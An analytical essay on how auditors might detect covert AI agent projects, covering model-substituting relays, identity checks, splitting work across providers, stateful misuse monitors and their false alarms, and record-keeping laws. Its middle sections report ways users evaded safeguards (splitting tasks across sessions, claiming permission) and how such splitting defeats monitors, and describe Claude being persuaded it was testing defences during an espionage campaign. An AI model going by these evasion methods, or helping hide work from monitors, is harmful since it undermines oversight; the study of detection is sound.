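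The provider's copy is more promising, because the text can reveal who wrote it. Anthropic says that it searched thirty days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states and found about 35 separate research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. It also says that Moonshot secretly passed almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude over ten days, so an American company received requests from people who had chosen a Chinese model. One of these customers, whom Anthropic thinks was probably linked to the Chinese military, had uploaded footage from hundreds of surveillance cameras to analyse one person's movements.

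An auditor could use the same approach on the agency. If the auditor knew the names of some journalists the agency was interested in, the provider could search its stored text for those names across all accounts. But the provider would be searching many innocent people's conversations, and would probably find journalists' own requests, so a court would need good reasons to allow it.

### When the relay serves a different model

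A request sent through a relay may never reach the provider of the advertised model. Zhang and colleagues tested eight models on each of three popular relays. They asked each of these 24 services questions designed to distinguish models, and compared the answers with those of known models. Eleven services failed to match the advertised model, and another three matched it poorly. Some answers resembled those of much cheaper open-weight models. On questions from a medical exam, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% when the researchers used it directly and about 37% through the relays.

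The matching method is fairly reliable. In a trial where the researchers knew which model was running, it wrongly flagged 3% of honest services and missed 5% of substitutions. In four of the eleven mismatches, the closest match was a newer or larger model than the one advertised, not a cheap replacement. The researchers limit their conclusions to the three relays they tested, so the failure rate may not hold for the tens of thousands that Team Cymru counted.

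Substitution makes a provider's records less useful for proving that something did not happen. If the agency thought it was using Claude but the relay was running an open-weight model, Anthropic would have no record of the use. The auditor couldn't tell this apart from the agency using no AI at all.

### Checks on identity and ownership

In April 2026 Anthropic began asking some users for a government photo ID and a live selfie when it sees signs of abuse, such as resale or use from an unsupported country. It bans accounts that don't comply. Honest users who are asked have to hand over sensitive documents, and those without suitable ID can lose access. Checking only suspicious accounts spares most people, but a relay account goes unchecked until it attracts attention.

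There is little public evidence that the checks work. Anthropic hasn't published how many relay accounts the checks removed or how many came back. Qian concludes that each new barrier has created a market for getting round it, including a trade in other people's identities, and that a banned relay can be running again within hours. This trade harms people who never used AI, because somebody can reuse their stolen or borrowed identities for financial fraud. The checks may still raise costs for relays, but the increase would matter little to a well-funded agency.

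Bans based on ownership have a similar record. Since September 2025 Anthropic has refused to serve any company majority-owned by companies from unsupported countries, wherever it operates. Other providers are less strict. The Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why* cites a report that OpenAI and Google supplied the Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, which was legal. Google said it allowed such use in Singapore and Hong Kong as long as customers did not distil its models. OpenAI let some Chinese-owned companies use its models in places where it could enforce its rules, and later suspended developers linked to Alibaba over suspected distillation.

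If Anthropic's figures are right, its ban did not stop Alibaba from reaching Claude, since the 151 million exchanges came in the following year. The ban may have made this use harder to see, because a subsidiary using false accounts lacks the contract and address that an open buyer would have. The ban also shuts out ordinary businesses because of who owns them, and it would not stop an agency from hiding its AI use from its own legislature.

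The US government briefly tried a harsher approach in June 2026, when it issued an export control directive covering Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic withdrew both models from all users, not just foreign customers, three days after releasing Fable 5. Access returned on 1 July.

There is more evidence for filters that examine the request, because they work whoever is asking. Anthropic says that the Chinese developer Zhipu gave up trying to extract Fable's hacking skills after the model's safeguards spoiled the results, and switched to models with weaker safeguards. In another case, filters limited a researcher working on bird flu to Anthropic's weakest models. Such filters can deny dangerous help to people the provider never identifies. They wouldn't expose the agency, because most of its requests are not dangerous in that sense.

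### Following payments and limiting accounts

Payment records helped Anthropic link DeepSeek's accounts to each other. They are less useful for finding a relay's customers, because the provider sees only how the relay pays. Customers pay the relay separately, often through a consumer payment app. Qian's account suggests that Chinese payment firms are best placed to identify these customers, but those firms will answer to Chinese authorities more readily than to a foreign court. A domestic auditor could check the agency's own spending, but an employee or contractor could pay a relay personally and claim the money back as a different expense.

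Providers could also refuse anonymous payment methods. That would make accounts easier to trace, but it would exclude people who have no bank card or who have good reasons for privacy.

To limit account sharing, a provider can also cap the number of requests from one account or the number of devices using it at the same time. This would make it harder for relays to undercut the provider's prices, which they can do partly because they share flat-rate subscriptions heavily. But if a cap halves what each account can do, a relay only needs twice as many accounts. When Anthropic banned nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly moved to a second group of accounts. Strict caps would also hurt honest customers whose usage resembles a relay's, such as a university laboratory with one subscription or a programmer running many agents.

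Anthropic now tries to identify the organisation behind a group of accounts before it acts, instead of banning accounts one at a time. This seems sensible, because banning a few accounts warns the organisation and leaves its other accounts running. However, it also lets suspicious accounts continue for a while.

### A duty to pass on the customer's identity

A law could require every reseller to verify its customers, keep their names, and pass an identifier to the next company in the chain. Banks do something similar when they send the sender's name along with many transfers. BIS's unfinished proposal for cloud hosts would have required foreign resellers to check their customers, but it covered rented computing power, not access to models.

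The identifier could be a permanent code instead of a name, as Seferis and Fist propose for cloud hosts. The reseller would attach it to every request, so the provider could see that thousands of requests came from one customer without learning who it was. An auditor with a court order could get the name from the reseller. This would also protect resellers, many of whom would not want to give a large provider a list of their customers. Resellers would still have to pay to check identities and store them safely, which would be hardest for small firms.

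No one has published a test of such a duty for AI. Relays would ignore it or make up the codes, so it would not have stopped the distillation campaigns. It might help providers notice relays, because an account that appears to serve many people but passes on no codes would look suspicious. Its main benefit would be among lawful intermediaries, where a provider would no longer lose track of a customer because two or three honest companies stood between them.

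That could matter a good deal for the agency, whose safest option is probably a contractor rather than a relay. The contractor would buy access lawfully and run the agents itself, and no stranger would get a copy of the files. But a duty to identify the customer would then reveal only the contractor's name, as with rented servers, unless the reseller also had to ask who the contractor was working for. A truthful answer would put the agency's name in the reseller's records, but if the contractor lied, an auditor would again need its invoices to the agency.

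## Splitting a project across requests and providers

Suppose the agency has 2,000 agents compiling files on journalists, and it buys a hosted model under its own name from a provider that stores all prompts and outputs. One agent asks the model to summarise an article, another to translate an interview, and a third to list the speakers at a conference. A newspaper, a university or a public relations firm might send the same requests, so an auditor could read any one of them and learn nothing about the project.

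The provider's record is complete but doesn't show the project's purpose, which appears only in the instructions to the controlling program. The agency can run that program on its own computers. AI agents routinely divide large jobs into small steps, so honest projects also reach the provider in pieces, and the division alone is poor evidence of concealment.

*Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* and *Hidden in Plain Sight* show that people can complete harmful tasks through requests that each look harmless. To recognise such a task, or the agency's project, somebody has to link the requests and judge them together.

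### Adding up weak evidence

Suppose 1 customer in 100,000 runs a covert project like the agency's, and such a project is 1.2 times as likely as ordinary work to produce each request. Before anyone reads a request, the odds that a customer runs such a project are about 0.00001 to 1. By Bayes' rule, each request multiplies the odds by 1.2, so after *n* requests they are 0.00001 × 1.2^*n*. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds gives the probability.

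| Requests judged together | Odds multiplied by | Probability of a covert project |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.2 | 0.006% |
| 20 | 38 | 0.04% |
| 40 | 1,470 | 1.4% |
| 60 | 56,300 | 36% |
| 80 | 2.2 million | 96% |

If the agency sends ten requests to each of eight providers, each provider has a suspicion of about 0.006% and no reason to investigate. Someone who could see all eighty requests would be about 96% sure.

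The calculation assumes that requests from customers of the same kind, covert or ordinary, are independent, so that one request gives no clue to the next. Real requests are not independent. A newspaper preparing a profile of a well-known journalist might send eighty related requests in an afternoon, and after the first few, the rest would add little evidence. If the eighty requests contained only as much information as forty independent ones, the pooled suspicion would be 1.4%. The result is also sensitive to the factor of 1.2. With a factor of 1.1, eighty independent requests would give about 2%. Nobody has measured this factor for covert government projects, so the example can illustrate how evidence adds up but can't be used to estimate how well an auditor would do.

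The agency would also send far more than eighty requests. At the earlier estimate of 3.6 million a day, each of eight providers would receive 450,000 a day. If those requests were independent, any one provider could identify the project within minutes. In practice, they would resemble each other and the work of many honest customers, so the evidence would stop growing long before it identified the project. Using several providers therefore protects small projects more than large ones, and a project as large as the agency's has to look like ordinary business to avoid detection.

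### Monitors that remember earlier requests

Many providers screen requests with a monitor, a second model that scores how suspicious a conversation looks. A standard monitor sees one conversation at a time. In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) measured how much it helps to give the monitor a memory of earlier requests. They call defences with such a memory "stateful", and their test is called Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses.

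They first needed questions that were harmful enough for safety-trained models to refuse and too hard for weak models, but answerable by strong models without safeguards. They generated 4,800 candidates and filtered them down to 50 biology questions and some on cybersecurity. They then tested whether detectors could distinguish between small requests derived from these harmful questions and small requests derived from related questions that models routinely answer.

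The researchers scored the detectors by AUC, the chance that a detector ranks a randomly chosen harmful example above a randomly chosen harmless one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Llama Guard, an open-weight safety filter, scored 0.60 when run on each request separately. Further training on a fifth of the examples raised this to 0.76.

To test the version with memory, the researchers simulated users with 10 to 400 past requests. The system kept up to 30 of each user's most suspicious requests and had a model judge them together. Memory raised the AUC only from 0.76 to 0.79 when the trained Llama Guard was the judge, but from 0.71 to 0.86 with a larger, stronger Llama model. All the detectors did worse when harmful requests were a small part of a user's history.

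An AUC of 0.86 is still low for finding something rare. If the scores of harmful and harmless users followed bell curves of equal width, a monitor with that AUC would catch only about 6% of harmful users at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. The test also assumes that the provider can link all of a person's requests, which it can't do if the person uses several providers or a relay.

Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, removed part of that assumption. Their monitor looks for related requests across all of a provider's accounts, without knowing who owns them. It works in four steps:

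1. A standard monitor gives each new request a suspicion score.
2. The system converts the request and its context into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and adds it to the cluster of earlier requests with the most similar embeddings.
3. If the request is fairly suspicious by itself, or its cluster has gathered enough suspicious requests from different sessions, the system selects the most suspicious ones.
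4. A language model reads them together and decides whether to allow the new request.

Comparing a request with a summary of each cluster takes much less computation than comparing it with every earlier conversation. The extra delay was negligible for about 99% of traffic because the fourth step rarely ran.

The researchers mixed conversations from 50 simulated hacking campaigns with 10 or 100 times as many harmless conversations from records of coding and web agents. They counted a campaign as caught if the monitor refused any of its harmful requests.

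| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Campaigns caught | Harmless conversations with a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | With memory across accounts | 81.1% to 87.2% | 2.35% to 3.09% |
| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | With memory across accounts | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Standard, more sensitive | 85.0% | 9.01% |
| 100 | With memory across accounts, more sensitive | 85.0% | 4.30% |

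Memory clearly helped, but both monitors did worse as the share of harmless traffic grew. In the linking example, ordinary customers outnumber covert projects by 100,000 to 1, a far higher ratio than any in the test. Brown and colleagues also had six people attack successive versions of the monitor for two months, and used the results to improve it. They still conclude that it "does not solve" the problem, because a determined attacker can hide evidence and finish part of a task.

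A monitor can also recognise a harmful task too late. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tested 17 monitor configurations on tasks that a user split up within a single conversation. It checked whether a monitor's first alarm came between the agent's first harmful commitment and the completion of the goal, a gap that was typically ten messages long. Monitors that judged the agent's actions were good at telling harmful conversations from harmless ones (AUC 0.95), but no configuration was good at raising its first alarm within that gap. The timing of the alarm would matter much more to a provider trying to stop an attack than to an auditor reading the records months later.

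All three tests used simulated conversations or users, and the harmful tasks broke rules that providers already enforce. The agency's project might break none of those rules, because whether it is reportable under a disclosure law depends on who ordered it and why. No published test shows how well a monitor would find such a project. Clustering might group thousands of requests about the same few journalists, but it would also include requests from the journalists' own newspapers.

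Monitors that remember earlier conversations also need stored text, which a provider doesn't keep under a zero-retention contract.

### The cost of false alarms

Suppose the eight providers pooled the records of 100 million customers, about 1,000 of whom were running covert projects. A monitor with a 0.1% false-alarm rate would flag about 100,000 innocent customers. Even if it also caught all 1,000 customers running covert projects, they would make up only about 1% of those flagged.

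The eighty pooled requests gave a 96% probability of a covert project because together they multiplied the odds by 2.2 million. A flag from this monitor multiplies the odds by at most 1,000, because a covert project is at most 1,000 times as likely to be flagged as an innocent customer. For 96% of its flags to be correct, a monitor that caught every project could flag only about 46 of every 100 million innocent customers.

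Existing monitors are nowhere near that. At the larger volume of traffic, the 2026 monitor had a detection rate of 65.8% and a false alarm rate of 1.47%. At those rates, the providers would flag about 1.47 million innocent customers to find 658 projects, or more than 2,200 for each project. This estimate is rough because the rates apply to conversations and campaigns rather than customers, and a customer who has many conversations has many chances to set off a false alarm. Pramod and colleagues set their monitors to allow false alarms on up to 10% of harmless conversations. If the same rate applied to customers, the providers would flag up to ten million innocent people.

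A second check would help if its mistakes were unrelated to the first monitor's. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, it would cut the number of innocent customers flagged from 100,000 to 1,000, and about half of the remaining flags would be correct. But it would have to cover all 101,000 flagged accounts, and if people did the work at an hour per account, it would take more than fifty of them a full year.

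Those people would read private conversations about illnesses, divorces and legal disputes. Journalists and academics who study surveillance might attract more suspicion than most, since their requests would resemble the agency's. If the provider also suspended flagged accounts, many customers would lose a tool they needed for work because of a pattern they couldn't see or contest.

### Logs on the user's own machine

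*Keep going bro, you've got this*, published by Cisco's threat research group Talos on 4 August 2026, examines prompt logs that AI tools such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini had saved on criminals' own machines. The criminals had accidentally exposed the files online, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026).

Talos found that some of the criminals had avoided safeguards by spreading risky work over several sessions and files. Others told the model that they had permission, and this often worked. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks Across Multiple Sessions* describes a toolkit in which no single agent had the full objective. In another case, the model objected only after it had supplied the basic software the user wanted.

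The Talos study shows that a user's machine can hold evidence that no provider has. In one log, a user switched from a model that refused a task to an unrestricted one, which completed it. The first model's provider would have seen only the refusal. The study doesn't show how common splitting is, because Talos gives no count of cases and its sample contains only people careless enough to leave their files exposed.

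For one French-speaking operator, Talos recovered instruction files, software and results, but no conversations. Talos could still establish the operation's purpose because the instructions described it. Similarly, an auditor might learn more from one page of instructions to the agency's controlling program than from millions of requests to a provider.

### What providers have pieced together

Providers have also linked harmless-looking requests without access to the user's machine. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them. A program outside Claude kept track of the overall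 plan and gave Claude small technical tasks that each looked legitimate in isolation. Anthropic estimates that AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work.

The group had also persuaded Claude that it was testing the organisations' defences. The sustained activity, which peaked at several operations a second, eventually exposed the group. Anthropic then spent ten days working out the extent of the campaign, banning accounts as it found them and notifying the authorities and the affected organisations.

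This account comes from Anthropic, which says it could see only the group's use of Claude, so its records would not show any use of other models. The case is good evidence that a provider can reconstruct a divided project, but detection seems to have come late, since the group had already broken into several targets. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that this way of working had spread to every class of attacker it investigated, from state services to lone individuals.

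The agency's project would be as sustained as the espionage campaign, but sustained use is not suspicious in itself. A bank running agents day and night on customer correspondence would produce a similar pattern. Anthropic's investigators could also recognise the espionage campaign as hacking once they looked at its tasks together, whereas the agency's combined tasks might look to them like the work of a press office.

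OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports the same ambiguity. Much of the harmful activity the company found consisted of requests, such as translating text or changing code, that could be innocent or abusive depending on context. OpenAI therefore looks at patterns of behaviour over time. It linked one group of Korean-language accounts that appeared to divide the work by subject, with each account focusing on one kind of task. Many of these accounts were active during the same short periods.

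### Who could lawfully pool the data

In 2025, OpenAI read Anthropic's public report on an influence operation and realized that the group behind the operation was one OpenAI had banned the year before. Both companies had already acted by then, so the connection came too late to help either detect its part of the activity.

Companies also share information privately. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Amazon's commitment to share threat patterns and indicators through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. *AI Integrity* (2026) proposes that the US Department of Homeland Security set up a centre where AI developers, data centre operators and the government would exchange information about attacks. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) suggests a dedicated organisation with its own membership rules and tiers of access, and calls for more legal clarity.

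Under these arrangements, providers would mostly share signs of known attacks, such as an internet address or a technical pattern. To find unknown projects, they would have to combine records of customers whom nobody yet suspects, which is much harder to justify legally. In the EU, a company needs a lawful basis to share personal data and can't freely reuse it for a new purpose. In the US, the Stored Communications Act restricts when some companies can disclose the contents of messages, though how far it applies to conversations with an AI model is unsettled. Business contracts often promise confidentiality, and competition law may limit what rivals can tell each other about their customers. A statute could settle many of these questions, but eight providers could not safely settle them by agreement.

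The providers might not have to share any text. In the example, each provider's ten requests multiply the odds by 6.2. If every provider sent only that number and a code for the customer, a central body could multiply the eight numbers and get the same 96%. The providers would have to calculate their numbers in the same way and use the same code for each customer. The agency could prevent a match by having a different contractor buy access from each provider.

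The central body would also hold a suspicion score for every customer, which governments would have reason to want. An agency head compiling files on journalists might be able to get the journalists' scores from it. If a security ministry ran the body, it could hide its own projects while watching everyone else's. An independent auditor who answered to a court or the legislature would be safer, but would still need strict limits on searches and data retention.

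### When part of the work leaves no record

Pooling can combine only the records that exist. If half of the agency's eighty requests went to an open-weight model on its own machines, the pooled suspicion would fall from 96% to 1.4%. It would probably fall further, because the agency has good reason to keep the most revealing work there. If each of the forty remaining requests were only 1.05 times likelier to come from a covert project, the pooled suspicion would be about 0.007%, no better than what each provider could work out alone in the original example.

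OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a project that the company could see only in part. A user the company linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, and ChatGPT refused. The user later used ChatGPT to edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without its help. The reports described a wider effort with at least hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and AI models running on the organisation's own hardware.

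OpenAI could find some online activity that matched the reports, but it had no records from those other models. It learned of the wider effort because one user polished the reports with a hosted model. If that person had used a local model for the reports as well, the pooled logs of every American provider might have shown only a refused request.

### What banks do about split transactions

American banks have long had to report cash transactions of more than $10,000 to the Treasury. If a bank knows that several deposits on the same business day were made by or for the same person, it must add them together, so deposits of $4,000 at three of its branches count as one of $12,000. This works because money is easy to add up and banks must verify who their customers are. AI providers could add up a customer's tokens or streams in the same way. The agency would use 3.6 billion tokens a day, which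 would exceed almost any daily limit on volume even if it divided the work among eight providers. But the total would not show whether the agents were processing tax forms or following journalists.

A bank can add up only the transactions it knows about. Someone who deposits $9,000 at each of eight banks might not trigger a report at any of them. US law therefore makes it a crime to divide transactions to avoid a report, whether at one bank or several. This offence, known as structuring, depends on the person's intent and can apply even if the money was obtained legally. In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors had to prove the defendant knew that structuring was illegal. Congress removed that requirement the same year.

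A disclosure law could include a similar offence of dividing AI work to avoid the duty to report it. This would give a contractor or official a reason to refuse to take part, and a prosecutor would not have to prove that the project itself was illegal. The offence would not help anyone detect the project, though, and intent would be harder to prove than with cash, because every AI agent splits its work and companies have good reasons to use several models.

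Even with cash, the offence has harmed people who were hiding nothing. In 2017, the inspector general for the US tax authority reviewed a sample of structuring investigations and found that the money was legally obtained in 91% of those where its source was clear. The authority had seized money from small businesses such as restaurants and petrol stations. Congress restricted such seizures in 2019. A law on AI use that treated splitting requests as suspicious in itself could harm ordinary users in the same way, on a much larger scale.

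Banks must also send the government a suspicious activity report when a transaction looks like a possible crime, and they may not tell the customer. The evidence on how useful these reports are is mixed. A survey of 19 large American banks by the Bank Policy Institute, which represents such banks, found that they reviewed about 16 million alerts in 2017 and filed about 640,000 reports, or one for every 25 alerts. Among the banks that tracked follow-up inquiries from law enforcement, a median of 4% of reports led to one. This figure probably understates the reports' value, because the institute's members want lighter duties and investigators can use a report without contacting the bank. A 2020 study by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, found that about 72% of the staff it surveyed at six law enforcement agencies had used bank reports in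 investigations between 2015 and 2018. This shows that investigators find the reports useful, but not how many crimes they would have missed without them.

The figures suggest that the reports are more useful as a collection to search than as individual warnings. Reports on AI use might work the same way, with an auditor searching them after a tip. They would have to go outside the executive branch, because otherwise the agency head might be among the first to read them.

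Since 2001, American banks have also been able to share information about suspected money laundering and terrorist financing with each other, with legal protection if they follow the rules. Sharing is voluntary, and there is little public evidence of how many crimes it uncovers. In a 2023 test on synthetic data, the Bank for International Settlements, an organisation owned by central banks, found that analysing data from several banks together revealed more laundering networks with fewer false alarms. Five Dutch banks tried something similar with real payments by business customers, but scaled back their joint company after the EU agreed rules restricting such monitoring.

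The same American law from 2001 also lets investigators ask the Treasury to send banks the name of somebody they reasonably suspect of money laundering or terrorism, and the banks must check their records for that person. An auditor with a similar power could send every AI provider the names of the agency and its contractors, and the providers would not have to search the other 100 million customers. The auditor would also need much less evidence, because they would already have grounds for suspicion. Under the same assumptions as before, if a tip had raised the probability of a covert project to 1 in 10, ten requests from one provider would raise it to about 41%, and twenty from two providers to about 81%.

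## Placing the duty on the organisation that directs the AI

An auditor who asks AI providers about an agency depends on companies that may never have heard of it. A disclosure law could instead require the agency to record the AI work it directs, wherever the model runs, and show the record to its overseers. Running 2,000 AI agents without a record would then be an offence, whatever the agents were doing.

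Under such a law, the agency would keep a register listing its AI systems, where each one runs and which official is responsible for it. For each large project, it would log the purpose, the person who ordered it, the instructions to the controlling program and the hours the agents worked. An auditor would get regular summaries and could inspect the full text. The duty would have to cover work that others do for the agency. Otherwise the agency could avoid it by hiring the consulting company with the five rented servers. The duty would also need a minimum threshold, so that officials don't have to report minor uses such as asking a chatbot to tidy up a paragraph. If the threshold were 10,000 agent-hours a quarter, the agency head's project would exceed it in five hours.

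The law would make some weak evidence much more useful. An auditor who finds an unexplained AI server in the agency's basement can currently prove little except that the agency owns it. If the agency had to register every system, a prosecutor could bring a case over an unregistered one without working out what the agents had read or written. The same would be true of a relay account an employee paid for.

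Because the agency head doesn't want a record, the law can work only if someone is likely to notice that the record is missing and the people responsible would then face consequences.

### The EU's logging rules

The EU AI Act already puts part of this duty on organisations that use AI. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their life. Article 19 requires the system's developer (the "provider") to keep the logs it controls. Article 26(6) gives the same duty to the "deployer", the organisation that uses the system under its own authority, which can be a public agency. Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging* notes that both must keep these logs for at least six months.

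These duties do not apply yet because the Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force in July 2026, postponed them. According to Whitenack's *EU AI Act compliance audit log*, negotiators had agreed that they would apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in other products.

The Act doesn't mention an agency that runs an open-weight model on its own servers, but its definitions suggest that the duties would apply. The Act exempts many open-source systems, but not high-risk ones. An agency that builds a system around a downloaded model and puts it into service under its own name would probably count as both provider and deployer. Agent Liability EU's *Documenting AI agent risk management for compliance* adds that a deployer can also become the provider by using a system outside its intended purpose. Deployers must keep logs "to the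 extent such logs are under their control", according to the text quoted in Cyberday's *Article 26.6*. An agency that ran the system on its own servers would control all the logs. If a contractor ran the agents, the agency could say that the contractor controlled the logs.

A bigger gap is that the duties depend on what the system is for. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes police profiling of suspects but not monitoring the press, so a culture ministry compiling files on journalists might have no duty to log anything. Even a high-risk system has to log only events that help people monitor its operation and risks. It doesn't have to record who ordered the project or why.

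Six months is also a short time to keep logs. The agency could lawfully delete the first day's log about six months after the project began, and the last day's about nine months after it began. If the project went undetected for twelve months, like the typical fraud in the ACFE's sample, an auditor might find that the agency had lawfully deleted all the logs.

Article 12 also does not require tamper-proof logs. Help Net Security points out that whoever controls the machines can edit ordinary logs undetected, so those logs have no value as evidence. Deployers that breach their duties can be fined up to €15 million or, for companies, 3% of worldwide turnover if that is higher. But each EU country decides whether its public authorities can be fined, so the agency might face no fine.

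### Bankers on WhatsApp

American financial regulators have already enforced a duty of this kind on a large scale. A Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule requires broker-dealers, the firms that trade securities for clients or themselves, to keep all messages about their "business as such" for at least three years, whatever device or app staff use, and to produce them promptly on request. Firms therefore archive their official email and chat systems and forbid staff to do business on any others.

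Staff at J.P. Morgan Securities ignored the ban. According to the SEC's *JPMorgan Admits to Widespread Recordkeeping Failures* (2021), the firm admitted that its employees often discussed business by text message, WhatsApp and personal email from at least January 2018 to November 2020, and that it had kept none of these messages. Those who broke the ban included managing directors and supervisors whose job was to enforce it.

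Arnston (2022), in *The J.P. Morgan Scandal and What It Means for the Future*, explains that regulators learned by accident that J.P. Morgan had not produced staff conversations it should have. They were investigating other matters when third parties handed over the same conversations. The firm later recovered some messages from employees' phones, but others were permanently lost.

The SEC then looked at other firms. The law firm Reed Smith reports that in many cases nearly everyone whose messages investigators sampled had used unapproved channels at least occasionally. The largest settlements came in September 2022 (ThinkAdvisor, *16 Firms Must Pay $2B Over Text Message Violations*, 2022). In two later rounds, the SEC rewarded firms that confessed.

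| Date | Firms | Penalties |
|---|---|---|
| December 2021 | J.P. Morgan Securities and affiliates | $125 million to the SEC, $75 million to the CFTC |
| September 2022 | 16 firms, with 11 institutions paying the CFTC | $1.1 billion to the SEC, $710 million to the CFTC |
| September 2024 | 12 firms, one of which paid nothing because it had reported itself | More than $88 million to the SEC |
| January 2025 | 12 firms, one with a reduced penalty for reporting itself | $63.1 million to the SEC |

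The last two rows come from the SEC's *Eleven Firms to Pay More Than $88 Million Combined* (2024) and *Twelve Firms to Pay More Than $63 Million Combined* (2025). Compliance Week's *SEC, CFTC off-channel communications penalties* puts the two regulators' combined penalties over the whole campaign at nearly $3.6 billion. The SEC's share was $2.3 billion from 95 actions, an average of about $24 million per action.

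In these cases the offence was failing to keep the messages, so the SEC did not have to show that any of them concealed a fraud.

### What changed after 2024

The campaign stopped when the SEC's leadership changed in 2025. In the agency's results for that fiscal year, reproduced in the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *SEC Announces Enforcement Results for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), the new leadership said that the cases had found "no direct investor harm", misread the law and wasted resources. Morrison Foerster's *Key Takeaways from the SEC’s FY 2025 Enforcement Results* notes that the results included no off-channel cases, although the January 2025 settlements fell within that fiscal year.

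The securities industry has also asked for looser rules. In *Modernizing Communications and Record Retention Rules*, its trade association, SIFMA, asked the SEC in October 2025 to narrow the kinds of messages firms must keep and to protect firms that make reasonable efforts. ThinkAdvisor's *Will the SEC Scrap This Vague Texting Rule?* reported in July 2026 that the SEC planned to propose in October that the "business as such" test be clarified or removed.

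The SEC's new leaders have a point that $2.3 billion is a lot for offences without an identified victim. But nobody can check deleted messages for harm to investors, and J.P. Morgan had admitted that its failures deprived investigators of evidence, in some cases permanently. Under a disclosure law, the agency head could likewise say that the missing logs had hurt no one, and the auditor would need those logs to check the claim.

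The penalties seem to have changed firms' behaviour. *SEC Off-Channel Sweep Led To Recordkeeping Compliance*, a commentary in Law360, argues that the campaign improved record-keeping despite the current chairman's criticism. This is an opinion from within the field, and no one has published a count of unrecorded messages before and after the campaign.

The SEC's rule was still in force when enforcement ended, simply because the people in charge no longer wanted to bring cases. This is worrying for overseers of government. Bank regulators at least don't work for the banks, but an agency head might be a political ally of whoever decides to prosecute.

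### Messages have a second copy

J.P. Morgan's failure came to light because some of the people at the other end of the messages kept their copies. When an agent sends a request to an open-weight model on the agency's own server, both ends of the conversation are on that server. A hosted model leaves a second copy with the provider, if the provider keeps text. The messaging cases are therefore good evidence that a logging duty can work for hosted models, but much weaker evidence that it can work for models on private hardware.

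The bankers' habit also involved many people, and the SEC says the firm's staff did not hide it from each other. It still lasted almost three years, and the published account credits no insider with exposing it. Perhaps people do not report breaches of a rule that their own boss is breaking.

Government officials have a similar duty. US federal employees who do official business on a private messaging account must copy the message to an official account within twenty days. In March 2025, senior US officials discussed air strikes on Yemen in a Signal group that was set to delete messages automatically. The public learned of it because one of them had added a journalist by mistake. Officials who deliberately break the rule face discipline by their superiors, but this is a weak deterrent when the superiors are in the same group.

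### Making officials sign

Fines are a poor punishment for the agency. J.P. Morgan's $200 million fine was about 0.4% of its parent company's 2021 profit, and the shareholders bore the cost. If a court fined the agency, the government would be paying itself with taxpayers' money, so the law would have to punish individuals instead.

A disclosure law could require the agency head and the heads of IT, finance and procurement to certify personally that the register is complete. The chief executives and finance chiefs of American listed companies have had to certify their financial reports since 2002, and knowingly certifying a false one can bring up to ten years in prison. Under a similar rule, each official would have a personal reason to ask about five new servers. To keep the project secret, the agency head would have to deceive the others or persuade them to risk prison.

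A certificate must be backed by evidence. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, written for smaller companies, says that most mid-sized ones have retention policies but often can't prove that these cover the particular AI systems they use. It also says that an organisational chart is not evidence of oversight, and calls for a named reviewer with the authority to intervene. An official who has signed for specific systems can't later claim that someone else was responsible for logging.

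### Checking the accounts

Auditors could compare the register with what the agency buys. But even the $1.5 million cost of buying the project's servers could go unnoticed in a large budget, and renting them would cost much less. If auditors checked a random 5% of payments and the contractor sent three monthly invoices, their chance of seeing at least one would be 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. With four such projects a year, the chance of seeing at least one invoice would be about 46%.

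Auditors may see an invoice for AI work without recognising it, especially if it says "consultancy". They could ask what the consultants produced and how, and look at the contractor's own spending on computing. It would be better still to check every contract that mentions research, analysis or data services, since these are the most likely cover for AI work. That would mean more paperwork for contractors that have nothing to hide, and small firms would find it hardest.

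Auditors could compare the capacity of registered hardware with its logged use. Forty GPUs provide 86,400 GPU-hours in ninety days. If the logs accounted for only 50,000 of those hours, but electricity readings showed that the chips had run almost constantly, the agency would have to explain the other 36,400. This would catch undeclared work on registered servers, but not work on extra servers in a contractor's building.

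### When records are missing

The agency head might prefer a penalty for missing logs to the consequences of showing them. Courts deal with this problem through adverse inference, which means assuming that lost evidence would have hurt the side that lost it. In US federal civil cases, a court can tell a jury to make that assumption about electronic records only if the party destroyed them intending to keep them from the other side. In 2023, the judge in Epic Games' competition case against Google told jurors they could assume that deleted chats would have been unfavourable to Google, and the jury found for Epic.

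A disclosure law could go further and presume that the agency had to report any large unlogged AI project. The official responsible would then have to show that the project was harmless. This presumption would suit decisions about budgets, promotions and dismissals better than criminal trials, where the prosecution has to prove guilt.

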